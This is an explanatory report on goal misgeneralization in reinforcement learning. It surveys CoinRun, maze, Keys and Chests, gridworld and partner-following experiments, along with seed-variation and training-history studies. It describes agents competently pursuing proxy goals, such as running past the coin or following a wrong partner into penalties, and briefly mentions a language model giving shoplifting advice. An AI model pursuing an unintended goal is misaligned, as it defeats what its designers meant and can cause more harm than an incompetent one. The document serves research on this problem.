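# Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning agents as underspecification of the rewarded feature

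## Rewards, goals and three ways training can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a numerical reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on (a video game, a simulated maze, a robot's surroundings) is its environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns the reward, which in many games is zero at nearly every step. The agent can find out which actions lead to reward only by trying them, since no teacher supplies the right action, and the reward often comes long after the action that produced it.

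An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In game-playing agents, the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. The network takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a probability for each possible move. Training adjusts the weights to increase the probability of moves that led to more reward.

"More reward" needs a definition, because rewards arrive at different times. The standard one is the return, the sum of all rewards from step $t$ onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

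$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, gives a worked example. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach counts for $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$, and the same reward after 17 steps counts for 0.84, so training favours the quicker route. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. The value of a state is the expected return from following a given policy from that state on, $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi]$. A state that gives no reward itself can still have a high value, such as a square next to the exit of a maze.

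Many of the agents in this literature learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy to record what happens and making several optimization passes over that record to adjust the weights. It is usually an actor-critic method, which trains two components together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the actor's value function and supplies the step-by-step critiques that drive the actor's updates (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017). Roughly, a move becomes more likely when it turns out better than the critic estimated and less likely when it turns out worse.

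The reward shapes the weights only during training, partly through the critic's estimates. A finished policy of the usual kind maps pixels to moves and has no input for reward, so whatever the designer meant it to learn from the reward can affect its behavior only through tendencies stored in the weights.

### Levels made by an algorithm

For years researchers mostly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels of the same games, so an agent could score well by memorizing a sequence of moves. To measure how much this happened, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple platform game called CoinRun. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles between them that kill on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A good player needs between 50 and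 500 steps to reach it, so the designers set a high discount factor of 0.999. At 0.99, the reward for a coin 500 steps away would be discounted to less than a hundredth of its full value.

CoinRun's levels are procedurally generated, meaning that an algorithm turns a number, the seed, into a layout, so the supply of new levels is practically endless. This let the experimenters train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and test them on new ones. With the baseline network, they found substantial overfitting (good scores on the training levels, worse ones on new levels) when agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels, and some overfitting even at 16,000. The best agents trained on an unlimited supply and encountered about two million different levels.

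CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, a test suite that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues released with *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Procgen's generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear, and agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on old ones. In a control experiment, the researchers trained agents on levels in one fixed order, where finishing one level led to the next, much as in an old arcade game. In most of the games the agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be learning to play, but when they were tested on levels in random order, they turned out to have learned almost nothing.

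The designers had good reason to expect varied levels to teach general skills. A memorized run of key-presses fails as soon as a pit moves, and a policy that copes with thousands of layouts has to respond to the pits and enemies on the screen. But this reasoning applies only to features that the generator varies. In CoinRun the coin lay at the far right of every level, in both training and testing, because the experimenters drew both sets of levels from the same distribution. A policy that headed for the coin and a policy that headed for the right-hand edge would have passed the test equally well. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) had already reported that generated levels can cure overfitting to particular levels but leave overfitting "on a higher level", to the distribution that the levels come from.

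### Competence without the intended goal

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in testing or in use. Suppose the training reward correctly reflects what the designer wants (the intended goal), but pursuing some other goal (a proxy goal) would produce nearly the same behaviour throughout training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, after a distribution shift, the agent stays competent but acts as if it were pursuing the proxy goal, and so earns little of the intended reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known case, in which an agent trained on CoinRun kept running to the end of the level after the experimenters had moved the coin, and generally ran straight past it.

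Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that, under their definition, an agent can act "as if" it is pursuing a goal without having an internal representation of the goal or a desire to pursue it. Formal versions of the idea differ over what behaviour should count. Here, "the agent's goal" means the goal that best describes what the agent does.

An agent can also fail after a distribution shift because it can no longer act competently, which is a failure of capability. Shah and colleagues show both this and goal misgeneralization in one agent. In a simulated three-dimensional world, the agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner, a scripted bot that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did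 nothing coherent. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it steered skilfully around obstacles and followed that partner from one penalty to the next, even though this agent's observations included its past rewards. It scored well below zero, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The main reason for treating goal misgeneralization as a separate problem is that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

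Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Without diversity, agents tend to memorize, and they act incompetently after a shift. Procgen's varied levels, designed to produce general skill, therefore also make it possible for an agent to pursue the wrong goal competently. Langosco and colleagues stress that the two conditions are far from sufficient, and the conditions don't explain why a given agent ended up with the proxy.

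### Three diagnoses and how to test for them

Reward misspecification occurs when the reward function rewards behaviour that the designer does not want. To test for it, the designer can use the training reward function to score the unwanted behaviour in the situation where it looks bad. If the behaviour scores well, the reward is at fault. For example, if a version of CoinRun gave a point for every step to the right, an agent that ran past a displaced coin to the end of the level would collect nearly all the available points. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction: under reward misspecification the unintended behaviour earns a high score, while under goal misgeneralization the agent scores poorly on the reward it trained on. The test must be applied after the shift because every candidate behaviour scores well during training, which is why the problem went unnoticed.

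Underspecification means that several solutions satisfy the training data and objective about equally well but behave differently elsewhere. For example, if we know only that $x + y = 10$, then $(3, 7)$ and $(5, 5)$ both fit, but they give different values of $x - y$. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a whole training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Shah and colleagues describe the same situation in terms of weights. Two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, give functions $f_{\theta_1}$ and $f_{\theta_2}$ that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Testing for underspecification therefore means looking for at least two such solutions.

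If several solutions score equally well in training, the score cannot determine which one the agent learns. That may depend on chance, for instance on the network's random initial weights. Otherwise it depends on inductive bias, which is anything in the network, the training algorithm or the input format that favours one of these solutions over the others. Langosco and colleagues accept this account of their own games. They write that the link from what is on the screen to the reward is underspecified in CoinRun, so goal misgeneralization is unavoidable if the inductive biases do not happen to match what the designer intended.

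By requiring that the solutions fit the training data "about equally" well, the test excludes what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure, where the training data favour the wrong solution. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information from the doctors' judgement that the picture of the skin may have lacked, so the most accurate predictor on the training images had to use it, and inductive bias had no equally good solutions to choose between. D'Amour and colleagues suggest telling the cases apart by training the same system repeatedly with different random numbers. A structural fault should show up the same way every time, whereas underspecified systems should vary between runs. Such variation is good evidence of underspecification, but its absence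 is weaker evidence against it, since a strong enough inductive bias could send every run to the same one of several equally good solutions.

Both of these diagnoses assume that the learner could have got it right. Under non-realizability it could not, because the true function or environment lies outside the set the learner can represent. Fitting a straight line to points on a curve has this problem, and more points will not help. Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun paper also includes a game with random mazes, in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. Exploring well requires remembering where it has already been, so the experimenters added a memory component to the network. Without one, the network would respond in the same way to two identical-looking corners whatever had happened before, and no setting of its weights would produce the best exploration policy. The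 term also applies to a learner that keeps a set of hypotheses about the world, if none of them matches the real world.

A problem is non-realizable if the learner cannot represent the right solution. Inspecting the network often cannot settle this, but researchers can train the same network on situations in which only the right solution earns reward and see whether it learns that solution. If it does, the network can represent it. Failure to learn is weaker evidence that the network cannot, because suitable weights may exist that training did not find.

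Two of the diagnoses can apply to the same agent. For example, a network that cannot represent the ideal policy may still be able to represent several second-best policies that score similarly in training.

### The two meanings of "misspecification"

The word "misspecification" has different meanings in AI safety and statistics. In AI safety, it commonly means that the designer wrote down the wrong reward. Shah and colleagues use it this way when they say of the sphere-visiting agent that there was "no reward misspecification", and elsewhere in the paper they contrast plain "misspecification" with underspecification. In statistics, a model is misspecified when its family of functions or distributions does not include the true one, which is non-realizability. D'Amour and colleagues follow the statistical usage in describing a model as "specified by a function class". A theorem about learning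 under misspecification in the statistical sense may therefore not apply to a badly written reward, but readers who see the same word in both fields can easily assume that it does. The rest of this report uses "reward misspecification" for the first meaning and "non-realizability" for the second, and never uses "misspecification" alone.

The diagnosis matters because each one leads to a different remedy and a different body of theory. If the reward was wrong, the designer should fix the reward. If training left the rewarded feature undetermined, the relevant theory concerns identifiability, which is whether a given kind of data, even in unlimited amounts, would single out one answer. More of the same levels would then be useless, but a few levels of the right new kind might be enough. If the learner could not represent the right answer, the relevant theory concerns what can still be guaranteed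 despite that limitation. Typically this is a best-in-class guarantee, which means the learner will do nearly as well as the best member of its own hypothesis class, whether or not that member is correct. Which of these theories bears on the goals that agents acquire depends on which diagnosis fits the agents that experimenters have observed pursuing the wrong thing.

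## Agents that pursue the wrong thing in generated games

The best-studied cases of goal misgeneralization come from a few small games. Langosco and colleagues altered Procgen levels to make CoinRun with a movable coin, a maze with cheese in one corner, and a game of keys and chests. Shah and colleagues built two grid worlds, one with monsters and one with trees, and tested the partner-following agent. The cases differ in how closely the proxy goal matched the reward during training. This matters for the diagnosis because an agent had no evidence to distinguish the two if they always coincided, but if they sometimes diverged, it learned the proxy despite some evidence against it.

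*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a level as "distinguishing" if optimal pursuit of the proxy goal can be clearly suboptimal for the intended goal. The probability of drawing a distinguishing level is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ after the shift, with $0 \le \alpha < \beta \le 1$. Goal misgeneralization is a particular risk when $\alpha$ is close to 0, and it does the most damage when $\beta$ is close to 1.

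### Proxies that matched the reward throughout training

CoinRun is the simplest case, with $\alpha = 0$. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as the most demanding Procgen games had needed. In training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, and touching it earned 10 points and ended the episode (one play of a level). For the test, they moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues note on the video page for their own version of the experiment that such an episode eventually times out and earns nothing.

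An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its score alone doesn't show whether the coin affected its path. To test this, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to agents they had trained with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, using ten random seeds. The agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not they could see the coin, so they had apparently collected coins only by bumping into them. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would have. The coin may have influenced that agent slightly, but far too little to stop it from running past.

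The corner maze experiment uses the same design. The agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. In the original Procgen game the cheese can be anywhere, but Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. To get there, it had to find a route through a maze it had never seen, and a mouse that only pushed up and to the right would soon get stuck against a wall. This rules out one simple explanation of the CoinRun result, that the agent had learned little more than to hold down one key.

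The partner-following agent belongs with these two, although its training was much more complicated. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) aimed to build an agent that could learn a route from a more knowledgeable companion within a single episode. In each episode, the agent has to discover a new cyclic order for the coloured spheres. It earns $+1$ for entering the next correct sphere and $-1$ for entering a wrong one. The agent may go round the cycle in either direction, so with $n$ spheres a random guess at the order is right with probability $2/(n-1)!$, which is one in three with four spheres and one in twelve with five. In training, the scripted bot that knew the order appeared and disappeared at random, so the agent had to remember the route as well as follow the bot.

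Several parts of the training encouraged the agent to rely on the bot. Besides earning reward, the network had to predict the bot's position, an extra task meant to make it attend to other players. When the researchers removed this task, the agent treated the bot as background noise and scored nothing. They also measured the agent's reliance on the bot:

$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

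CT stands for cultural transmission, and $E$ is the bot's score. The three $A$ terms are the agent's scores when the bot is present for the whole episode, for the first half only, or not at all. An agent that doesn't use the bot has a CT near 0. A pure follower does as well as the bot while it is present and scores nothing without it, so $A_{\text{full}} = E$, $A_{\text{half}} = E/2$ and $A_{\text{solo}} = 0$, and its CT is 0.75. An agent that follows the bot and then remembers has a CT close to 1.

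In a small empty world with four spheres, the agent learned to follow the bot, then to remember what the bot had shown it. Eventually it no longer needed the bot and began testing possible orders for itself, so its CT fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising. The agent that Shah and colleagues later tested never reached this last stage. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the first report on that agent, explains that an automatic curriculum kept the tasks hard enough that the agent still needed the bot. The curriculum widened the range of training worlds, adding larger and rougher ones, whenever CT rose above 0.85, and narrowed the range whenever CT fell below 0.75.

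The bot was close to perfect throughout training, so whenever it was in view, following it had the same result as visiting the spheres in the right order. For their test, Shah and colleagues kept a partner in view for the whole episode and used worlds with obstacles and five spheres. One partner moved at random, and another, the "anti-expert", always went to a wrong sphere next. The anti-expert led the agent to a score well below zero. Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen similar behavior. After watching a wrong route, their agent kept repeating it even when the bot had gone.

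The agent could observe its penalties but had not necessarily learned to use them. In training, penalties had hardly ever meant that a visible partner was wrong, so the agent had little chance to learn to stop following when it was penalized. The earlier agent in the small empty world did learn to work out the order by trial and error, which suggests that this kind of network can learn to respond to its own rewards, at least in easy worlds.

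### Proxies that matched it only in part

Langosco and colleagues adapted the maze game Keys and Chests from a Procgen game called Heist, following a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening a chest earns reward. With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, the agent can open at most $\min(k, c)$ chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In test levels the ratio was reversed, so half of the keys were useless.

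On the test levels, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this proxy partly because it is less sparse than the intended goal, so the agent succeeds at it more often.

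Training distinguished keys from reward, whereas it did not distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Picking up a key earned nothing, and an agent that gathered keys but avoided chests would have scored zero. But the training levels never contained a surplus key, so holding one more key raised the expected return. A critic's high value for keys was therefore accurate on those levels and wrong only on the test levels. Training also gave the agent little incentive to do things in a particular order. With the experimenters' discount factor of 0.999, a chest opened 50 steps late still counted for $0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$ of its full reward.

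The value of $\alpha$ in this game therefore depends on how one words the proxy goal. Every training level is distinguishing if the proxy is "collect keys and do nothing else", since a perfect key collector would earn nothing, but hardly any are if it is "take every key, and use them to open chests". The agent's behaviour at test is closer to the second version. So training contained enough information to show that keys did not earn the reward, but almost nothing to discourage the agent from taking every key.

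Monster Gridworld, a game Shah and colleagues built on a 14 by 14 grid, has the same structure. The agent starts among five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it is carrying a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear and the score stays the same. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it cannot simply outrun them. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples once the monsters are gone.

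The experimenters trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on the shortest episodes had good reason to collect shields. Later in a long episode, a trained agent has often destroyed every monster, and shields are useless from then on. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting them and ate fewer apples than those trained on 200. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, picking up shields about as often as an agent moving at random once the monsters were gone.

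Shah and colleagues point out that the short episodes contained the relevant information, since the agent sometimes earned a point for eating an apple and never earned one for picking up a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in 25 steps. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit the training, from always preferring shields to preferring them only while monsters are present, and they place their agent somewhere in the middle. It collected too many shields but still went after apples. This is a weaker result than the one in CoinRun, where the agent almost ignored the coin.

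In Monster Gridworld the agent brought about the distribution shift itself, by destroying the monsters. Tree Gridworld takes this further by removing the division between training and testing. The agent acts and learns continuously on a grid of 10 by 10 squares that nobody resets, and it earns a point for each tree it cuts down. New trees grow, but more slowly when few are left. With $n$ trees standing, out of a maximum of 10, the chance of a new one at each step is

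$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

The formula gives 0.3 with ten trees standing, though the grid is then full. It gives about 0.22 with five trees, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. Cutting the last tree is therefore disastrous, and the best policy is to leave trees standing when they become scarce.

At first, the agent moved at random and rarely cut down trees. As it got better at cutting, its reward rose until it had removed all the trees from most of its 256 parallel copies of the grid. It then got almost no reward for a long period. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when only one to three were left, and later to cut freely only when there were seven or more. In a variant where trees could not grow back on a bare grid, the agent never recovered.

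Shah and colleagues consider the agent to have a misgeneralized goal when its reward first peaks. Until then, it had been so clumsy that getting better at cutting always increased its reward, so its experience was consistent with both "cut trees sustainably" and "cut trees as fast as possible". This is the easiest to dispute of their examples with trained agents. An agent that has never seen a bare grid could not have learned that trees stop growing back, so one could equally say that it did not know what cutting too many would do. It did correct itself once it had that experience, provided that the trees could return.

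### What these demonstrations leave open

Often more than one proxy goal fits what the agent did. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the CoinRun agent might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall rather than for the right-hand end, but their further tests, including one with a wall the agent could pass through, suggested that it had learned to move right. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early write-up of the same experiments by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), grouped the corner maze with CoinRun as a case where the agent had learned a simple pattern of movement, whereas the later paper calls the corner a "location" proxy. A commenter on the early post, adamShimi, had objected that finding the corner of a maze seems much more complex than always moving right. The later description seems better because moving in a fixed direction would not get the mouse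 through the maze.

The same reader suggested that the agent in Keys and Chests may instead collect all the keys first and then open all the chests. This would also explain why it chases the keys displayed in the inventory, since they look like keys it has yet to collect and it can never finish collecting them. An agent that follows this order loses some time but still does what the designer wanted, whereas an agent that mainly pursues keys may leave chests unopened. The agent's average return was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels, which counts somewhat against the milder reading, but only if the two sets of levels had similar numbers of chests that could be opened. Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour with words like "routinely" and "occasionally" and give no counts that would settle the question.

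This uncertainty affects some claims more than others. It is much easier to show that an agent is not pursuing the intended goal than to say exactly what it is pursuing instead. Jacob Hilton, one of Procgen's designers, commented on jbkjr and Langosco's post that there was "no doubt" that trying to reach the end of the level was a better description of the CoinRun agent than trying to reach the coin. That seems right, and the invisible-coin test supports it. But each test separates only the features the experimenters chose to separate. Moving the coin separates it from everything that stayed at the end of the level, but doesn't separate those other things from each other. Langosco and colleagues had to build a separate test to see whether a maze agent would choose an object of the right colour or one of the right shape.

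These examples also cannot show how common goal misgeneralization is. Experimenters usually choose a feature that could stand in for the reward, keep the two together in training, and then separate them. When the agent fails, this proves that such failures can happen, but the experimenters picked the feature because they expected it to cause one. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples offer little information about how likely the problem is in practice. They propose a better measurement: take features that happened to stay fixed in training, vary them one at a time, and count how often the agent turns out to have the wrong goal.

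The partner-following agent is the main exception. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe its behaviour as something "we didn't design", and Edward Hughes, one of the agent's makers, brought it to their attention. That makes it better evidence that goal misgeneralization can arise in ordinary research without anyone trying to produce it. But it is a single case, and nobody has counted the agents that researchers tested in the same way and found to be fine. The paper's main examples include only one other that Shah and colleagues did not construct, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting, and they list it as only a possible example. The cases they collect from earlier literature include image classifiers, such as one that took rulers in photographs of skin lesions as a sign of cancer, but no other game-playing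 agent that went wrong without anyone intending it.

Bhoopchand and colleagues also wanted an agent that copies its partner. When they showed it a wrong route and it repeated the route, they presented this as evidence that information passed from the bot to the agent. In another test, the bot demonstrated one of the two correct directions round the cycle, and in 1,000 trials every cycle the agent completed went in the bot's direction. The agent succeeded by that standard, but they also say that it has the wrong objective from a safety point of view, and that this is unsurprising because it had met only near-perfect experts. The reward was for visiting spheres in the right order, so the agent did misgeneralize by the definition used here. But its training was designed to keep it dependent on its partner, so findings about it may not apply to agents whose designers had no interest in imitation.

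These failures are also hard to predict. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still asks how to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones. To study this, the researchers train agents to seek either one object or two in sequence.

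## Retraining the same agent with other seeds and in other orders

D'Amour and colleagues proposed a test that retrains the same network with different random seeds. The seed is a number that fixes every random choice in training, including the network's initial weights, the order of the data and, in a generated game, the levels. They first check that the retrained networks score almost equally on new data similar to the training data. Then they compare the networks on a stress test, a set of inputs designed to bring out one particular behaviour.

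D'Amour and colleagues check two simpler explanations for why the networks differ under stress. Some networks may have been slightly better to begin with, so the researchers test whether ordinary scores predict scores under stress. They also check that the differences are larger than scattered random errors would produce.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (2020) reports results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their training seed. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The evidence of underspecification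 is the more than twentyfold increase in spread, rather than the fall in the average, which a fault shared by every copy would also cause.

### The yellow gem and the red line

The best-known use of this test on game-playing agents began with a second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at a random place in each maze so that position could not serve as a proxy. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to go by either colour or shape. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). If the designer wanted lines, this is goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues write that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds, which might suggest that such agents simply prefer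 colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Training one agent in the original mazes took 40 hours on a graphics processor, and the red line often vanished when the program shrank the image for the agent. They therefore built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours, where touching either test object ended the episode. This cut training time to 40 minutes per agent, and they trained over 1,000 agents.

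They defined an agent's preference as the share of test levels in which it reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. When they made the second object invisible, an agent still hit it about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference. They also recorded episode length to distinguish a change of goal from a loss of competence. Trained agents needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random needed 96.

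In their first experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line over the gem and others still chose the gem, mostly without losing competence. The red-line test alone would have made the agents' preferences look almost uniform.

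Their explanation starts from how the agent receives an image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so a network can earn the same reward by learning to find a yellow line through either its red or its green channel. If it uses the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the line it trained on, whereas a yellow gem has the right brightness but the wrong shape. If it uses the red channel, the green line is barely visible and the gem is the better match. An arbitrary choice of channel could therefore explain why one agent seems to prefer shape and another colour.

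To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, where a pure red line is invisible in the green channel. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they used both channels. If the explanation is right, the agents that favoured the green line over the red one should also favour the yellow gem over the red line, because they can hardly see red. In a regression, preference between the lines accounted for 56% of the variance in preference between the gem and the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$). The link was substantial but weaker than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well.

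Another result fits the channel explanation badly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel carries any information about the line, and expected no misgeneralization. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents again split roughly evenly between the two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this. They also inferred the channels from the agents' choices and did not look inside the networks, so the channel account is probably only part of the explanation.

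For their largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a white line, which shows up in all three channels and so offers more ways to solve the same task. They trained 512 agents and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Exactly one, which they call Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. They measured each preference over 1,000 levels, so chance in testing doesn't explain Agent-439's choice, although a search through this many measurements will find some oddities, and they dismiss one of their listed outliers as a statistical artefact. If such agents turn up once in 512 runs, an experimenter who trains 50 has only about a 9% chance of seeing one.

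The seed in these experiments changed both the initial weights and the training levels, so the results can't show which of the two changed an agent's preference. This matters little for the diagnosis, because no training level of either kind rewarded colour and shape differently. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied the two sources separately in another setting, with five seeds for the initial weights and three for the order of the data. Neither source affected accuracy on familiar data, but both affected accuracy on unfamiliar data to a similar degree, by more than 90% in the most extreme case.

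### Agents trained on two goals in turn

An agent's earlier training is another source of arbitrary variation, and unlike a seed, it might help predict how the agent generalizes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained 12 agents in mazes of 8 by 8 squares, each to reach an object with a different combination of colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They then trained eight copies of each agent further, each copy on a different red or black goal, which added 96 agents with two stages of training. Their main analysis covers these 108 agents. Including others trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze, they trained 298 agents.

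For testing, the researchers added one new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached each object first or reached neither.

Brown and Young first asked whether these choices were coherent, since training had never required an agent to choose between two rewarded objects. They treated the objects as players in the Elo system from chess, which gives each player a score and predicts the result of a match from the difference between the two scores. They fitted scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. Excluding near-ties, the scores picked the more frequently chosen object 89.73% of the time. An agent's choices in some mazes therefore predict its choices in others, and one ranking of objects describes it fairly well.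 The figure does not measure how well anyone can predict that ranking from the agent's training.

The rankings nevertheless clearly reflected that training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still favoured blue things and diamonds after the second stage, although neither was rewarded in that stage. On average, the two-stage agents kept their preferences for the first target's colour and shape.

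Goals that shared a feature interfered with each other. When an agent had already trained on a red object of another shape, training on a red cross strengthened its preference for red and taught it much less about crosses than an untrained network would have learned. An agent that already heads for red things collects the new reward from the start, so training has little left to correct. Swapping the two stages could therefore change the final ranking considerably when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared none.

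### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then built a model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients. It leaves out the maze and the network's 4.8 million weights, and simulates the training of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. The vector $w$ holds these numbers. Another vector, $\phi$, describes an object by marking which colour and which shape it has. The model gives the object a value

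$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $S$ is a ten-by-ten matrix that sets how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to another. When two objects $a$ and $b$ are in the maze, the predicted chance of reaching $a$ first is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1},$$

and the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a stage of training with a single object, the model computes the chance $p$ that the agent reaches it, $p = e^{v}/(e^{v}+1)$, and adjusts $w$ in 100 small steps to increase

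$$J = p + \tau\, h(p).$$

The first term is the reward. The second, in which $h(p)$ is the entropy of the choice, is largest when $p$ is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Each step moves $w$ in proportion to

$$(1 - \tau v)\, p\,(1-p)\, S^{\top}\phi .$$

The steps shrink to zero once $v$ reaches $1/\tau$. With the fitted value $\tau = 0.698$, this happens at $v \approx 1.43$, where the simulated agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time. A second stage starts from the first stage's final $w$, which is how earlier goals continue to affect the model.

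An outer loop fits the constants $S$, $\tau$ and the common starting value of $w$. It simulates the training of every agent, compares the predicted choices with the observed ones, and adjusts the constants to reduce the difference. There are 57 constants in total for all 298 agents.

If $w$ starts at zero and training runs to the end, the value of any other object $\phi'$ after training on $\phi$ has a simple form:

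$$v' = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top} \phi}{\phi \cdot SS^{\top} \phi}.$$

The fraction measures how similarly the network responds to the two objects. With the numbers fitted for an agent trained on a red cross, a blue cross gets 63% of the value of the original goal and a red ring only 25%, so this agent should follow shape. For an agent trained on a red diamond, a blue diamond gets 42% and a red ring 47%, so this agent should slightly favour colour. The trained agents differed in the predicted direction, with the one trained on the cross relying more on shape and the one trained on the diamond more on colour.

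The formula also accounts for the interference between goals. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has 42% of the value at which training stops. The second stage has to supply only the other 58%, and crosses gain correspondingly less. Brown and Young point out that the formula resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts that an animal learns little about a new signal if an older one already predicts the food.

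They measured the fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones, which is zero when the two match. The table gives the average divergence for their model and some alternatives, fitted to all the data.

| Method | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
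| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Best possible fit with one value per feature, chosen for each agent separately | 0.125 |

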